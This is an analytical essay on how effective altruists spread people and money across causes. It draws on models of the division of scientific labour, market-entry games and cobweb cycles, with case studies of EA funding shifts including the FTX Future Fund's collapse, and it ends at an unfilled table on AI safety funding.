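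Scientists get credit for a discovery only if they make it first, even if a rival finishes just a week later. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this rule as a way to divide effort among research programmes so that society benefits most. The rule makes sense for a problem like the structure of DNA, where a second discovery adds little. Charity is usually different, since a second malaria programme can save as many lives as the first if it works somewhere else.

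The argument for selfish motives also depends on whom we compare the egoists with. An altruist who considers what she would add doesn't always join the favourite. If all 20 chemists are using X-rays, she sees that switching would raise the community's chance from 58.9 to 64.1 percent. Altruists who choose in turn this way reach 12/8, the best split. Egoists stop at 15/5 because each looks at the average chance per person, as with shared credit. Kitcher calls people "altruistically rational" if they will pursue a theory they think inferior when that helps the group.

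Altruists have a further advantage when a method needs a critical mass. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose either method reaches its highest chance of success with eight people. The community has a 60 percent chance of success if everyone works on X-rays, but would have a 90 percent chance with a 12/8 split. An egoist who switched methods alone would cut her chance of the prize from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who takes the whole team along, and in this example three people who switched together would each gain slightly. An altruist would switch even alone, because the X-ray method has more people than it needs.

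So effective altruists shouldn't need a race for credit to spread out across causes, provided that they consider what they would add to a cause instead of simply joining the one they think most important. But the rewards they do receive may discourage them from spreading out. Someone who helps prevent a pandemic is unlikely to win a prize for it, and a junior researcher may look more able if she agrees with her colleagues.

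### When sharing results ends the search

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find out, and they get evidence only about methods that somebody is using. In 1954 a gastroenterologist examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, because he had used a stain that doesn't show them well. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that these bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

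The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this kind of mistake in 2010. His scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. They start with random estimates of how often each method works, use whichever currently looks better, and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. Zollman compared a ring, where each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a network where everyone hears from everyone. After 10,000 rounds, the whole group had settled on the better method more often in the ring. When everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all drop the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake.

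Unlike people in a cascade, Zollman's scientists can see the evidence behind their colleagues' choices, but they can still all settle on the worse option. A community that publishes everything could make the same mistake about pandemics if one discouraging report led everyone to leave the field.

Stubbornness can also keep both methods in use. When Zollman gave his scientists strong initial opinions, the fully connected group did best, because its members kept testing both methods while the evidence built up. But stubborn scientists in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs diversity only until it has tested the options properly.

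These simulations don't show that effective altruists should share less. The better method works 50 percent of the time and the other 49.9 percent, so a group that settles on the wrong one loses only 0.2 percent of its successes. When the difference is easier to detect, almost every group finds the better method, and slow communication mostly delays the discovery. Zollman's simulated scientists never use a method just to learn about it, but altruists can publish all their results and pay a few people to keep testing the unpopular option.

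### Followers and mavericks

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon doubt that Kitcher's and Strevens's results are robust. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions leads to qualitatively different behaviour. In both models, scientists know how many people are using each method and how its chances of success depend on that number, which is more than most people choosing a cause know.

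*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a research topic as a landscape that scientists explore without a map. Each of its 10,201 squares is a possible approach, and the square's height is the importance of what a scientist would discover there. Two hills rise from a flat plain. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" prefer unvisited ones. The table shows how much of the two hills different groups had explored after 200 to 1,000 rounds.

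| Community | Share of the hills explored |
|---|---|
| 400 followers | 17% |
| 10 mavericks | 12% |
| 400 followers and 10 mavericks | 28% |
| 400 mavericks | 90% |

Weisberg and Muldoon argue that mavericks help followers get unstuck. They point out that adding ten mavericks raises the share explored by 11 percentage points in a group of 400 followers but by only 8 in a group of 100, although one would expect the mavericks to find less that is new in the larger group. This is some evidence for their claim, but ten mavericks explore 12 percent by themselves, so the mavericks' own exploration could account for the whole increase.

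The table also shows a uniform group doing best. Weisberg and Muldoon recommend a mixture only because they assume that mavericks, who can't borrow their neighbours' techniques and equipment, cost more. They don't calculate how many mavericks a community should have.

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports programming errors in two of the original model's three search rules. One was the rule for "controls", who ignore each other and serve as the baseline. According to the published description, they should have walked across the plain in nearly straight lines, but in the program they stood still 98 percent of the time. In the runs where ten controls found both peaks, they took 6,075 rounds on average. Ten scientists who walked straight ahead and ignored the hills took 1,855. Alexander and colleagues conclude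 that uniform groups can sometimes beat mixed ones, and that in more rugged landscapes it may be impossible to know whether dividing the work will help.

Other philosophers have found support for part of the original idea. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the all-maverick group's better results to implausible modelling choices, and presents a different landscape in which explorers and followers benefit from each other, though not in every case. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, finds that diversity helps only when the problems are hard enough. Choosing among causes is probably a hard problem in this sense, because feedback is slow and early results can mislead. That is a reason for a community to want some explorers, but it doesn't determine how many.

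### How many people should explore

As a very rough rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours would put 5 to 30 percent of the community's resources into gaining information, through research or by trying out new approaches. In a community of 3,000 dedicated members, that means 150 to 900 people. 80,000 Hours guesses that the actual number is lower, because most people cluster in a few popular areas. In its illustrative portfolio, priorities research and neglected areas together get 27 percent, near the top of the range.

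The right number of explorers depends partly on how long the community can use what they find. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 members spend a year exploring, and the community loses a tenth of the good it would have done that year. They have a one in ten chance of finding a cause that would let the community do 20 percent more good every year. If the discovery is useful for ten years, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10, or a fifth of a year's work, which is twice the loss. If it is useful for only three years, the expected gain is 6 percent of a year's work, which is less than the loss. People with short AI timelines should therefore want less exploration of this kind than people with long ones.

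Nearly all of the gain comes from other people following the explorers to the new cause. 80,000 Hours likewise says that the gain is smaller when a community responds slowly, and adds that there may not be enough people who are good at exploring.

### The case for concentration

Some work achieves little until many people are doing it. In Kitcher's critical-mass model, if either method needed all 20 chemists to reach its full potential, an even split would succeed 45 percent of the time and putting everyone on X-rays 60 percent. Kitcher shows that whenever a method needs the entire workforce or more, everyone should join the more promising one.

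A large field can also justify projects that small ones can't. 80,000 Hours points out that making 1,000 people 1 percent more effective is worth as much as adding ten people. Suppose a training programme needs 20 staff and makes everyone in its field 1 percent more effective. It is worth running in a field of 3,000 people, where it adds the equivalent of 30 people, but not in three fields of 1,000, where it would add only ten per field. This argument is weaker for services that all causes can share, such as a job board or tax advice.

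Deadlines are a further reason to concentrate. In another of Kitcher's models, a community has two rival theories with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its current problems before the time comes to judge. The chance of that is *p*. Dividing is better when

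*p* · *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) · *u*₁

For example, let *u*₁ be 10, *u*₂ be 6 and *p* be one half. Dividing is worth 3. If the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, concentrating is worth 2, so the community should divide. If they are 70 and 30 percent, concentrating is worth 4, so it should concentrate. If a deadline halves the chance of settling the question in time, dividing is worth only 1.5, and the community should concentrate even at 60/40.

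### Contrarian work and contrarian beliefs

These models support having some people work on unpopular options, but those people needn't believe the majority is wrong. The people in Kitcher's historical examples did believe it. Alexander du Toit, for instance, kept defending continental drift in the 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out, and he turned out to be right. But someone can also work on pandemics while suspecting that AI risk matters more, as Greg Lewis did. Such a person may find it easier than a believer to leave once the evidence is clear, which fits Zollman's view that diversity should be temporary.

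A community can also have too many contrarians. In Kitcher's first example, the eighth person to take up model-building raises the community's chance of success and the ninth lowers it. Someone who goes against the majority on principle, without checking how many others already have, could easily be the ninth and so lower that chance.

The case for contrarians is weakest when one person's action commits everyone. 80,000 Hours cites a thought experiment in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. If ten people each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging publication safe, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. For risky actions like this, 80,000 Hours advises following the median view.

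## Why simultaneous and delayed responses overshoot

A contrarian who checks how many others have taken up the unpopular option can still help overcrowd it, because other people may be checking at the same time. Suppose the community in the model is split 50/50 between AI risk and pandemics, with marginal returns of 0.06 and 0.02. Each of the 50 pandemic workers has good reason to move, and when they reconsidered in turn, they stopped at 75/25. If all 100 members instead act on the same survey at the same time, the split becomes 100/0.

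The logarithmic formula breaks down for a cause with nobody in it, so suppose one person missed the survey. At 99/1, the community does as much good as 55 people split 75/25 would. Before anyone moved, it did as much good as 88 people split that way. The next survey shows that pandemics now have by far the higher marginal return, and if everyone responds again, the split becomes 0/100. Everyone used accurate figures and calculated correctly, without copying anyone else. Their only mistake was assuming that the others would stay where they were.

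A pandemic worker who knows this still can't tell whether to move, because she should move only if most of the others stay, and they face the same choice. If they all follow the same argument, they all go wrong, like Regan's two people when only one should push the button. The 50 pandemic workers would do much better if each tossed a coin to decide whether to move. On average 25 would move, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3.5. The community would waste only about 0.3 percent of its effort on average.

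### Ten empty places

People who look for neglected work have the same problem in reverse. Suppose 100 people notice a cause that has room for ten. If they all enter, there are 90 too many, and if each leaves it to the others, all ten places stay empty. If each enters with probability 0.1, the expected number of entrants is ten, with a standard deviation of three. The chance of exactly ten entering is only 13 percent, but on average just over one place stays empty.

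*Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) describes a game in which *N* people choose whether to enter a market with capacity *c*, and the payoff from entering falls steadily as more people enter. If everyone uses the same mixed strategy, meaning that each person enters at random with the same fixed probability, the equilibrium probability is (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1). With a capacity of ten and 100 people, that is one in eleven. Someone who enters then expects nine others to enter, for a total of ten, and with ten entrants the payoff from entering equals the payoff from staying out.

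Altruists might accept more crowding than this. If a person does 1 unit of good in one of the ten places and could do only 0.2 elsewhere, leaving a place empty loses more good than having one person too many, and the best probability is about one in eight.

To choose a probability, people also need to know how many others have noticed the gap. If 300 people notice the ten places and each enters with probability 0.1, about 30 will enter. Someone who hears of a gap on a popular podcast should therefore enter with a lower probability than someone who hears of it over dinner, but she can rarely tell how many other listeners could fill it.

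Differences in taste can spread people across careers much as random choice would. In the discussion of *The career coordination problem*, a post on the effective altruism forum, one commenter advised people to ignore coordination and follow their inclinations, because it is hard to become an expert in something you don't love. Another replied that many people could come to love several kinds of work, and could choose among these by asking where they will be needed most in a few years. That seems right for any one person, but if all the flexible people rely on the same forecast, they will crowd into the same field.

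### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) describes 100 people who rely on different forecasts to decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. The people don't consult each other and know only how many came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone shares will defeat itself: "If all believe few will go, all will go."

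Arthur simulated this by giving each person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever rule had been most accurate so far. Attendance averaged 60 but never settled there. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who expected a crowd stayed at home. The rules in use kept changing, but at any time about 40 percent of them predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer. If 70 percent had predicted a crowd for a while, only 30 people would have come, and people would have switched to rules that predicted about 30.

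A community could similarly have the right number of people in a cause on average over ten years but the wrong number in most of them. The result also depends on how varied people's prediction rules are. Arthur points out that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would turn up every week. A community whose members all accept one organisation's judgement that a field is short of people has much the same problem until the organisation changes that judgement.

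### Entry experiments

Many economists have had people play entry games for money. The average number of entrants is usually close to the equilibrium number, but individuals don't behave as any equilibrium predicts. Duffy and Hopkins thought people might need more practice, so they ran the same game for 100 rounds. Two standard theories of learning predict that eventually some players will always enter and the rest will always stay out.

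In one version, players learned only their own payoff after each round. In another, they knew the rules and also learned how many people had entered. Neither group came close to sorting until near the end. In the last version, players could also see what every other player had chosen and earned, and they sorted themselves much sooner. Neither theory had predicted that this extra information would help.

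This suggests a community might gain more from publishing who plans to do what than from only publishing the totals for each cause. But the players had 100 attempts with the same group, while most people choose a career only a few times, and the people around them keep changing.

In those games, all entrants received the same payoff. In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment in which entrants were ranked against each other. The top entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. When there were five too many entrants, they broke even as a group. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on a test of skill such as a trivia quiz.

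More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Some groups were volunteers who had been told in advance that being good at trivia would help them earn money. In most of their skill rounds, the entrants lost money overall. Players generally expected the average entrant to lose but thought they themselves would do better than average. The volunteers forgot that their rivals had also volunteered because they were good at trivia, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call "reference group neglect". A graduate who is the best programmer in her class could make the same mistake when applying for AI safety jobs.

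Grieco and Hogarth also observed reference group neglect, but they think excess entry happens because people like taking uncertain bets on subjects they feel competent in, not because they are overconfident. Don Moore and Daylian Cain found in 2007 that people enter contests too often when the task is easy and avoid them when it is hard. So misjudging the competition can leave too few people working on a cause that looks difficult.

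### The market for engineers

Most careers also require training, so people respond to a shortage years before they can help fill it. Economists describe the effects of this delay with the cobweb model, named after the pattern it makes on a supply and demand graph. According to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023), three economists worked it out separately in 1930, and others used it to explain cycles in pig prices. Richard Freeman applied it to American engineers in the 1970s, most fully in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

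The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* illustrates the cycle with NASA. When the agency was founded in 1958, demand for engineers jumped, but new ones took about four years to train. Salaries rose, employers complained of a shortage, and more students chose engineering. When these students graduated, there were too many engineers, so salaries fell. Fewer students then enrolled, which led to the next shortage.

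These swings may shrink or grow. Suppose employers hire 10 percent more engineers when pay falls by 10 percent. If a 10 percent cut in pay makes the next class 5 percent smaller, a 10 percent surplus leads to a 5 percent shortage, and the swings die out. If the same cut makes the next class 20 percent smaller, each swing is twice as large as the last.

Syverson's *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988) extended Freeman's analysis to 1986. First-year enrolment rose from about 30,000 to 80,000 during the 1950s, fell in the early 1960s, recovered, and fell sharply in the early 1970s. It then climbed to a record in 1982 before falling again. Changes in the number of young people don't explain these swings, since the number of 18-year-old men was still growing during the early-1970s fall. Freeman's equations, in which students respond to salaries and large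 graduating classes push salaries down, accounted for about 90 percent of the variation from 1948 to 1967.

This is less convincing than it sounds, because the equations also include national spending on research and development. Some of the swings came from changes in demand and would have happened even if students had perfectly foreseen each other's choices. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students look ahead also fits the data reasonably well. In an earlier version of this work, summarised in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, students were less likely to choose engineering when many others were already studying it, which makes the swings smaller than in the simple cobweb model.

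The two accounts are hard to tell apart using past data. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* reports that a cobweb model of occupational choice fits almost as well as one with rational expectations, although the two behave very differently in simulations. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* shows that the number entering a profession can still rise and fall in cycles when people forecast wages rationally and can change occupation freely.

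Altruists respond to reports of shortages more than to salaries, but the delay is the same. *The career coordination problem* describes a 2018 conference where many people planned to become AI researchers, some of them from unrelated fields. It raises the concern that if advisers kept recommending whatever was scarce at the time, many newly trained people would eventually compete for the same few jobs.

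### A model with a delay

A simple rule shows how large a response a delay can turn into a cycle. A field needs 100 people and has 20. *N*(*t*) is the number working in it in period *t*, and

*N*(*t*+1) = *N*(*t*) + *k* · (100 − *N*(*t*−1)).

People decide after seeing how many are working in the field, train during the next period, and start work in the period after that. Each period, they try to fill a share *k* of the visible gap. The table starts with two periods at 20.

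| Period | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| 4 | 75 | 120 | 180 |
| 5 | 85 | 120 | 100 |
| 6 | 91 | 110 | 20 |
| 7 | 95 | 100 | 20 |

When *k* is 1, 80 people see the gap in period 0 and start training. In period 1, still only 20 people are at work, so another 80 start. The first group brings the field to 100 in period 2, and the second brings it to 180 in period 3. People then leave in the same way, and the cycle repeats every six periods. When *k* is 0.25, the field approaches 100 without passing it.

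The thresholds come from the distance to the target, *d* = *N* − 100, which follows *d*(*t*+1) = *d*(*t*) − *k* · *d*(*t*−1). Trying the solution λ^*t* gives λ² − λ + *k* = 0, so λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4*k*))/2. If *k* is 1/4 or less, both values of λ lie between 0 and 1 and the gap closes smoothly. If *k* is larger, 1 − 4*k* is negative, so λ is complex and the field oscillates, with the size of the swings multiplied by √*k* each period. Between 1/4 and 1, the field overshoots but eventually settles. At 1 the swings stay the same size, and above 1 they grow until the field is empty.

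Longer delays lower both thresholds. With a delay of *m* periods, settling down requires *k* to be below 2·cos(*m*π/(2*m* + 1)). Matsunaga gives this general condition in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, and it goes back to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976). The limit for avoiding overshoot altogether is *m*^*m*/(*m* + 1)^(*m*+1).

| Delay in periods | Largest *k* with no overshoot | *k* at which swings stop shrinking |
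|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

If the delay is four years, people who try to fill only half the gap each year will still produce growing swings.

### What dampens the cycle

The most effective remedy in this model is to count the people in training. In period 1, anyone who knew that 80 people were already in training would see that the field needed no more. The rule then becomes *N*(*t*+1) = *N*(*t*) + *k* · (100 − *N*(*t*)), which has no delay. Even with *k* = 1, the field reaches 100 in period 2 and stays there.

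*The career coordination problem* asked 80,000 Hours to publish what its advisees were planning. A staff member replied that the organisation had considered this, but its advisees might not be representative and the numbers alone wouldn't show how much good one more person would do. She also worried that poor data could mislead people. Another commenter thought that some data, with suitable caveats, was often better than none. The model supports the commenter, since even a rough count of trainees would have stopped most of the second group of 80. But publishing the gap also tells more people about it. If 300 people see that 80 are needed and all start training, there will be 220 too many, however accurate the figures.

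Communities therefore also need ways to stop everyone from responding at once. If a fellowship admits 20 people every six months, later applicants can see what happened to earlier ones. Donors can close part of a gap and look again before giving more. Such partial adjustment is slower, which matters most to people with short AI timelines. If the field's work matters most in period 3, the field has only 60 people by then when *k* is 0.25, but 100 when *k* is 0.5, and having the extra people in time may be worth the overshoot in period 4.

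Reversible commitments also help. When 100 people apply for one job, the 99 who fail lose only the time they spent applying, but they lose much more if each took a six-year doctorate to qualify. Shorter routes into a field reduce the delay. According to the National Academies' account of the engineering market, after the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers could adjust within a year, which made cycles faster and changes in pay smaller. Donors can also save money when a cause is crowded and spend it when there is room, much as traders store a crop after a good harvest.

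80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* recommends that people choosing a profession by salary look at its average pay over many years, adjusted for inflation, instead of its pay today. This works if pay swings around a stable level, but would mislead someone entering a field whose needs are growing fast.

### When the target moves

In the model, the field always needs 100 people. Suppose instead that the number needed starts at 100 and rises by 80 each period. With *k* at 1, the field's size is then 20, 20, 100, 260, 420 and 500 in successive periods, while the number needed is 100, 180, 260, 340, 420 and 500. The field still grows in bursts, but it never has too many people. Syverson makes the same point about engineers: there need be no glut if demand keeps growing quickly enough to absorb each new class. The 80,000 Hours staff member thought that AI policy and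 technical AI safety could take many more people before returns fell much.

The number of people a field needs can also fall while newcomers are training. Suppose a field has 20 people and needs 100, and exactly 80 start training. If the field needs only 60 by the time they finish, it will have 40 too many.

People may also leave a crowded field more slowly than they entered it, especially if they spent years training for it. If nobody left, the field with *k* at 1 would reach 180 and stay there. Syverson describes research by the economist Peter Pashigian on American lawyers, whose numbers rose and fell less sharply than those of engineers. Pashigian concluded that the cobweb model didn't describe this market, because the supply of lawyers responded too slowly and the periods of balance and imbalance lasted too long.

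Participants in the National Academies workshop thought that turning points in demand might matter most to people considering a doctorate, but noted that these show up in the data only years later. A student can therefore find out how many people are training ahead of her more easily than whether there will still be demand for them.

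## Booms and reversals in the effective altruism community

Effective altruists have several times moved people or money towards a cause or career and later turned back. An overshoot means that resources passed the level people could have justified with what they knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. A later decline doesn't prove that this happened. A health agency that hires 200 contact tracers for an outbreak and lets them go when it ends may have had the right number all along. A field can also shrink because its main donor went bankrupt. And a field that has overshot may never shrink.

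*Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (Todd, 2022) describes the funding bar as the cost-effectiveness of the last grant worth making. More money lowers the bar, and funders overshoot if they lower it so far that, given the information they had, they would have done better to save the money. Todd reports that GiveWell's marginal charity was about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers around 2015, seven times in 2021 and eight times in 2022. For longtermist causes, which aim to protect the distant future from dangers such as AI and engineered pandemics, he guesses that the bar fell from 10 units to 2 and then rose to 3. On these figures, most of the fall since 2015 had not reversed by mid-2022.

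### Earning to give, career capital and talent gaps

The movement's early career advice was to earn a high salary and donate much of it, and at first this made sense. MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, recalls that in 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism had about a dozen people working in a basement room rented from an estate agent. Starting salaries were £15,000, and the Centre could pay them at first only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire savings. A donor giving $50,000 a year could have paid for two more people.

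By 2015 Good Ventures was providing far more money, and Todd argued that funding had grown faster than the number of people able to use it. 80,000 Hours began to say that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term, and that the movement was short of talent. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how many talented people, especially recent graduates, then couldn't find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned. Its organisations needed particular skills that most new graduates didn't have, such as the ability to do excellent AI safety research.

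80,000 Hours had also encouraged people to build "flexible career capital", meaning skills, contacts and credentials that are useful in many careers. Its guide to coordination admits that this led people into "generic prestigious options" such as consulting and software engineering when they could have become experts in the most pressing problems. According to *Our mistakes*, the organisation noted at the end of 2017 that it had listed consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top of its career ranking, although it thought they were rarely the best start for people focused on its top problems. It planned to publish a clarification the following January. A year later, its old article still misrepresented its views, because the equivalent of two full-time staff were responsible for hundreds of pages.

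Vaidehi Agarwalla, commenting on Todd's post, pointed out that 80,000 Hours had now publicised and then corrected four messages.

| Message | Later correction |
|---|---|
| Earn to give | Only a small proportion of people should do this in the long term |
| Consider management consulting | First consider going straight into priority careers, policy or start-ups |
| Focus on talent gaps, not funding gaps | Name the specific skills that are missing |
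| The movement has a funding overhang | Say how far the funding bar has moved |

Todd accepted that this pattern was real to some extent, and thought earning to give had been the most damaging of the four. But he doubted that anyone had chosen the wrong career because of the phrase "funding overhang", and 80,000 Hours had not retracted most of its main positions.

People who chose to earn to give in 2013 didn't overshoot, because money was scarce then. Those who made the same choice after 2015 because of old advice may have. The case against the advice on career capital is stronger, because the staff already believed something different from the advice on their website. Nobody seems to have counted how many people followed each piece of advice, so we can't say how large any overshoot was. Some people made the opposite mistake. *My mistakes on the path to impact* is a first-person account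 by someone who spent most of a degree on community building and donation decisions, and who regrets having built too little broad career capital.

Readers can also overshoot because they misunderstand what their advisers want. In early 2020, a staff member at 80,000 Hours asked several highly engaged community members how the organisation valued work on AI, then asked the staff the same question. The members overestimated how highly it valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist work, by a factor of two to five. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go to AI as it did. If the staff wanted 30 percent, for example, a reader trying to help them reach that share would have aimed for 60 percent.

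80,000 Hours decided against correcting the misunderstanding with a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had persuaded people more strongly than intended. It promoted other careers instead, and by July 2022 it thought its recent content probably understated how much AI mattered. AI safety later needed many more people, so the misunderstanding may have done some good, though readers in 2019 could not have known that it would.

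### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had held him up as an example. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. About $34 million went to effective altruism itself, $30 million to reducing biological risks and recovering from catastrophes, and $20 million to AI.

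The fund moved quickly. It gave more than 100 people grantmaking budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their recommendations within 72 hours. One of these people came across a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within a day, and he turned down a law firm. His grant was one of more than 30, worth between $1,450 and $175,000 each, that paid for people to change careers or develop their skills. But the fund accepted only 4 percent of the more than 1,700 proposals from its open call.

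MacAskill, who advised the fund, thought in May that the movement might be spending too little. Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and planned to give away nearly all of it. If the fund gave away $300 million that year, it would still be giving $1.2 billion less than a 5 percent return on the combined fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang. MacAskill concluded that frugality now mattered less and people should start projects that could use a lot of money. He also warned that cryptocurrency was hard to value and that total funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes".

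FTX crashed in November. The Future Fund's staff resigned together, and Fortune (2022) quotes their letter saying there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. Creditors might also reclaim grants that had already been paid, so the health charity 1Day Sooner didn't dare to spend $350,000 it had received. Devex reported that the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, which had expected support for several years, was urgently looking for other donors. The losses also affected organisations that supported others. Fortune (2022) lists grants of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which advises large donors.

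Grantmakers and grantees could have known about the volatility and that the money came from one company, since both were public. It seems right, as a lawyer told Bloomberg, that charities couldn't be expected to find a fraud that large investors had missed after doing significant checks of their own. Our World in Data did turn down $7.5 million after starting its checks, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000, but neither would say what had worried it.

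If a donor has a 20 percent chance of failing each year, a promise of three annual payments has only a 51 percent chance of being kept in full. An organisation that hires people for three years on such a promise needs reserves or a second donor. MacAskill argued that the movement should prepare especially for the possibility that funding would grow, because it could achieve more if that happened. That is a good reason to have plans ready, but a much weaker reason to take on commitments before the money arrives. The Future Fund's giving was modest compared with the fortune it seemed to have, so the collapse alone doesn't show that it overshot. People who relied on years of further payments and had no reserves or other funding were the most likely to have overshot.

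Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, paused most new longtermist commitments after the crash. It invited stranded grantees to apply but warned them that it expected its bar for funding to rise. To set the new bar, its staff ranked nearly all their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) reports that about 40 percent of the money would still have qualified, and another 30 percent would have under certain conditions.

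Open Philanthropy said it didn't consider the roughly half of grants that fell below the new bar to be bad. The bar had risen because FTX's money was gone, the value of Meta's shares had fallen, and there were more good applicants. A grant that is worth making when two large funders are active may not be worth making when one has to cover both their grantees. Open Philanthropy still expected its longtermist giving to stay level or rise, because many good opportunities had lost their funding.

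### Whether total funding fell after 2022

It is hard to tell whether the movement as a whole had less money after FTX collapsed. For *Historical EA funding data* (2025), Jacco Rubens combined the grants databases of four funders with summary figures from a fifth, adjusted the amounts for inflation and removed duplicate grants. The analysis initially reported a steady decline in funding since 2022. A reader used its figures to calculate the changes between 2022 and 2024.

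| Cause | Change in recorded funding, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Global health | −9% |
| Longtermist causes | −13% |
| Animal welfare | −23% |
| Building the movement and other support work | −21% |
| Other | +23% |

Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database seemed to lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more that year than Rubens had estimated. The figures also left out Longview and Founders Pledge. Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers had included these and many smaller funders in a separate comparison, and found that funding rose between 2023 and 2024. After adding the new data, Rubens withdrew the conclusion that funding was declining.

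The corrected figures don't establish a steady rise either, because Rubens couldn't make the same additions for earlier years. A fuller count of 2025 will look larger than an incomplete count of 2022 even if funding didn't change. The totals also depend on who counts as an effective altruist funder, since many other foundations support the same charities. Foerster (2026), in *EA Grants Database*, announced a website that regularly gathers the major funders' published figures. Donors should therefore see changes sooner, but the website will still miss grants that funders haven't published.

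A donor who believed the first version might have rushed to fill a gap that other funders were already filling. Most of the correction came from funders outside the original five and from unpublished grants, both of which a single donor would have had trouble finding.

### Causes that lost priority after 2020

Members' stated priorities have also risen and fallen. In the movement's surveys, ratings for nuclear security, climate change and mental health rose between 2018 and 2020, then fell until 2024. Climate change and mental health received their lowest ratings so far in 2024, while ratings for AI risk and animal welfare kept rising.

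The timing doesn't suggest a simple response to events. The survey's analysts list the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine among the likely reasons for the 2020 peak, but Russia's full-scale invasion came in February 2022. If members had been responding to news about nuclear danger, their ratings for nuclear security should have risen after the invasion. The peak may also reflect a general change in mood, since ratings for most causes peaked in 2020. Respondents rate each cause separately, so they can raise every rating without deciding which causes should get less.

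The test concerns resources, and ratings only measure opinions. Commenters on Rubens's post reported that several small organisations working on catastrophic risks had shrunk. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, had to cut back heavily. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were also smaller. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money.

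Rubens's own breakdown showed more money for AI and about the same as in the previous five years for other catastrophic risks. But it covered only Open Philanthropy's grants, so it would not show whether these organisations had lost money from other funders. They could also have lost funding to other groups working on the same risks. None of this shows that nuclear or climate work had more money than it could use in 2020, and the reports raise the possibility that some of it now has too little.

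Nuclear security lost two sources of funding within a few years, without either funder copying the other. The MacArthur Foundation, which was not an effective altruist funder but had long been the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would wind down its nuclear grants. The Future Fund, which had given Longview $15 million partly for grants on nuclear weapons policy, stopped because it had no money after FTX failed in 2022. By 2024 at least one member was recommending nuclear security on the movement's forum as a gap for donors to fill.

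### AI funding in 2025 and 2026

The largest current boom is in AI safety. The table gives figures compiled in mid-2026 for the five funders that expected to give most.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
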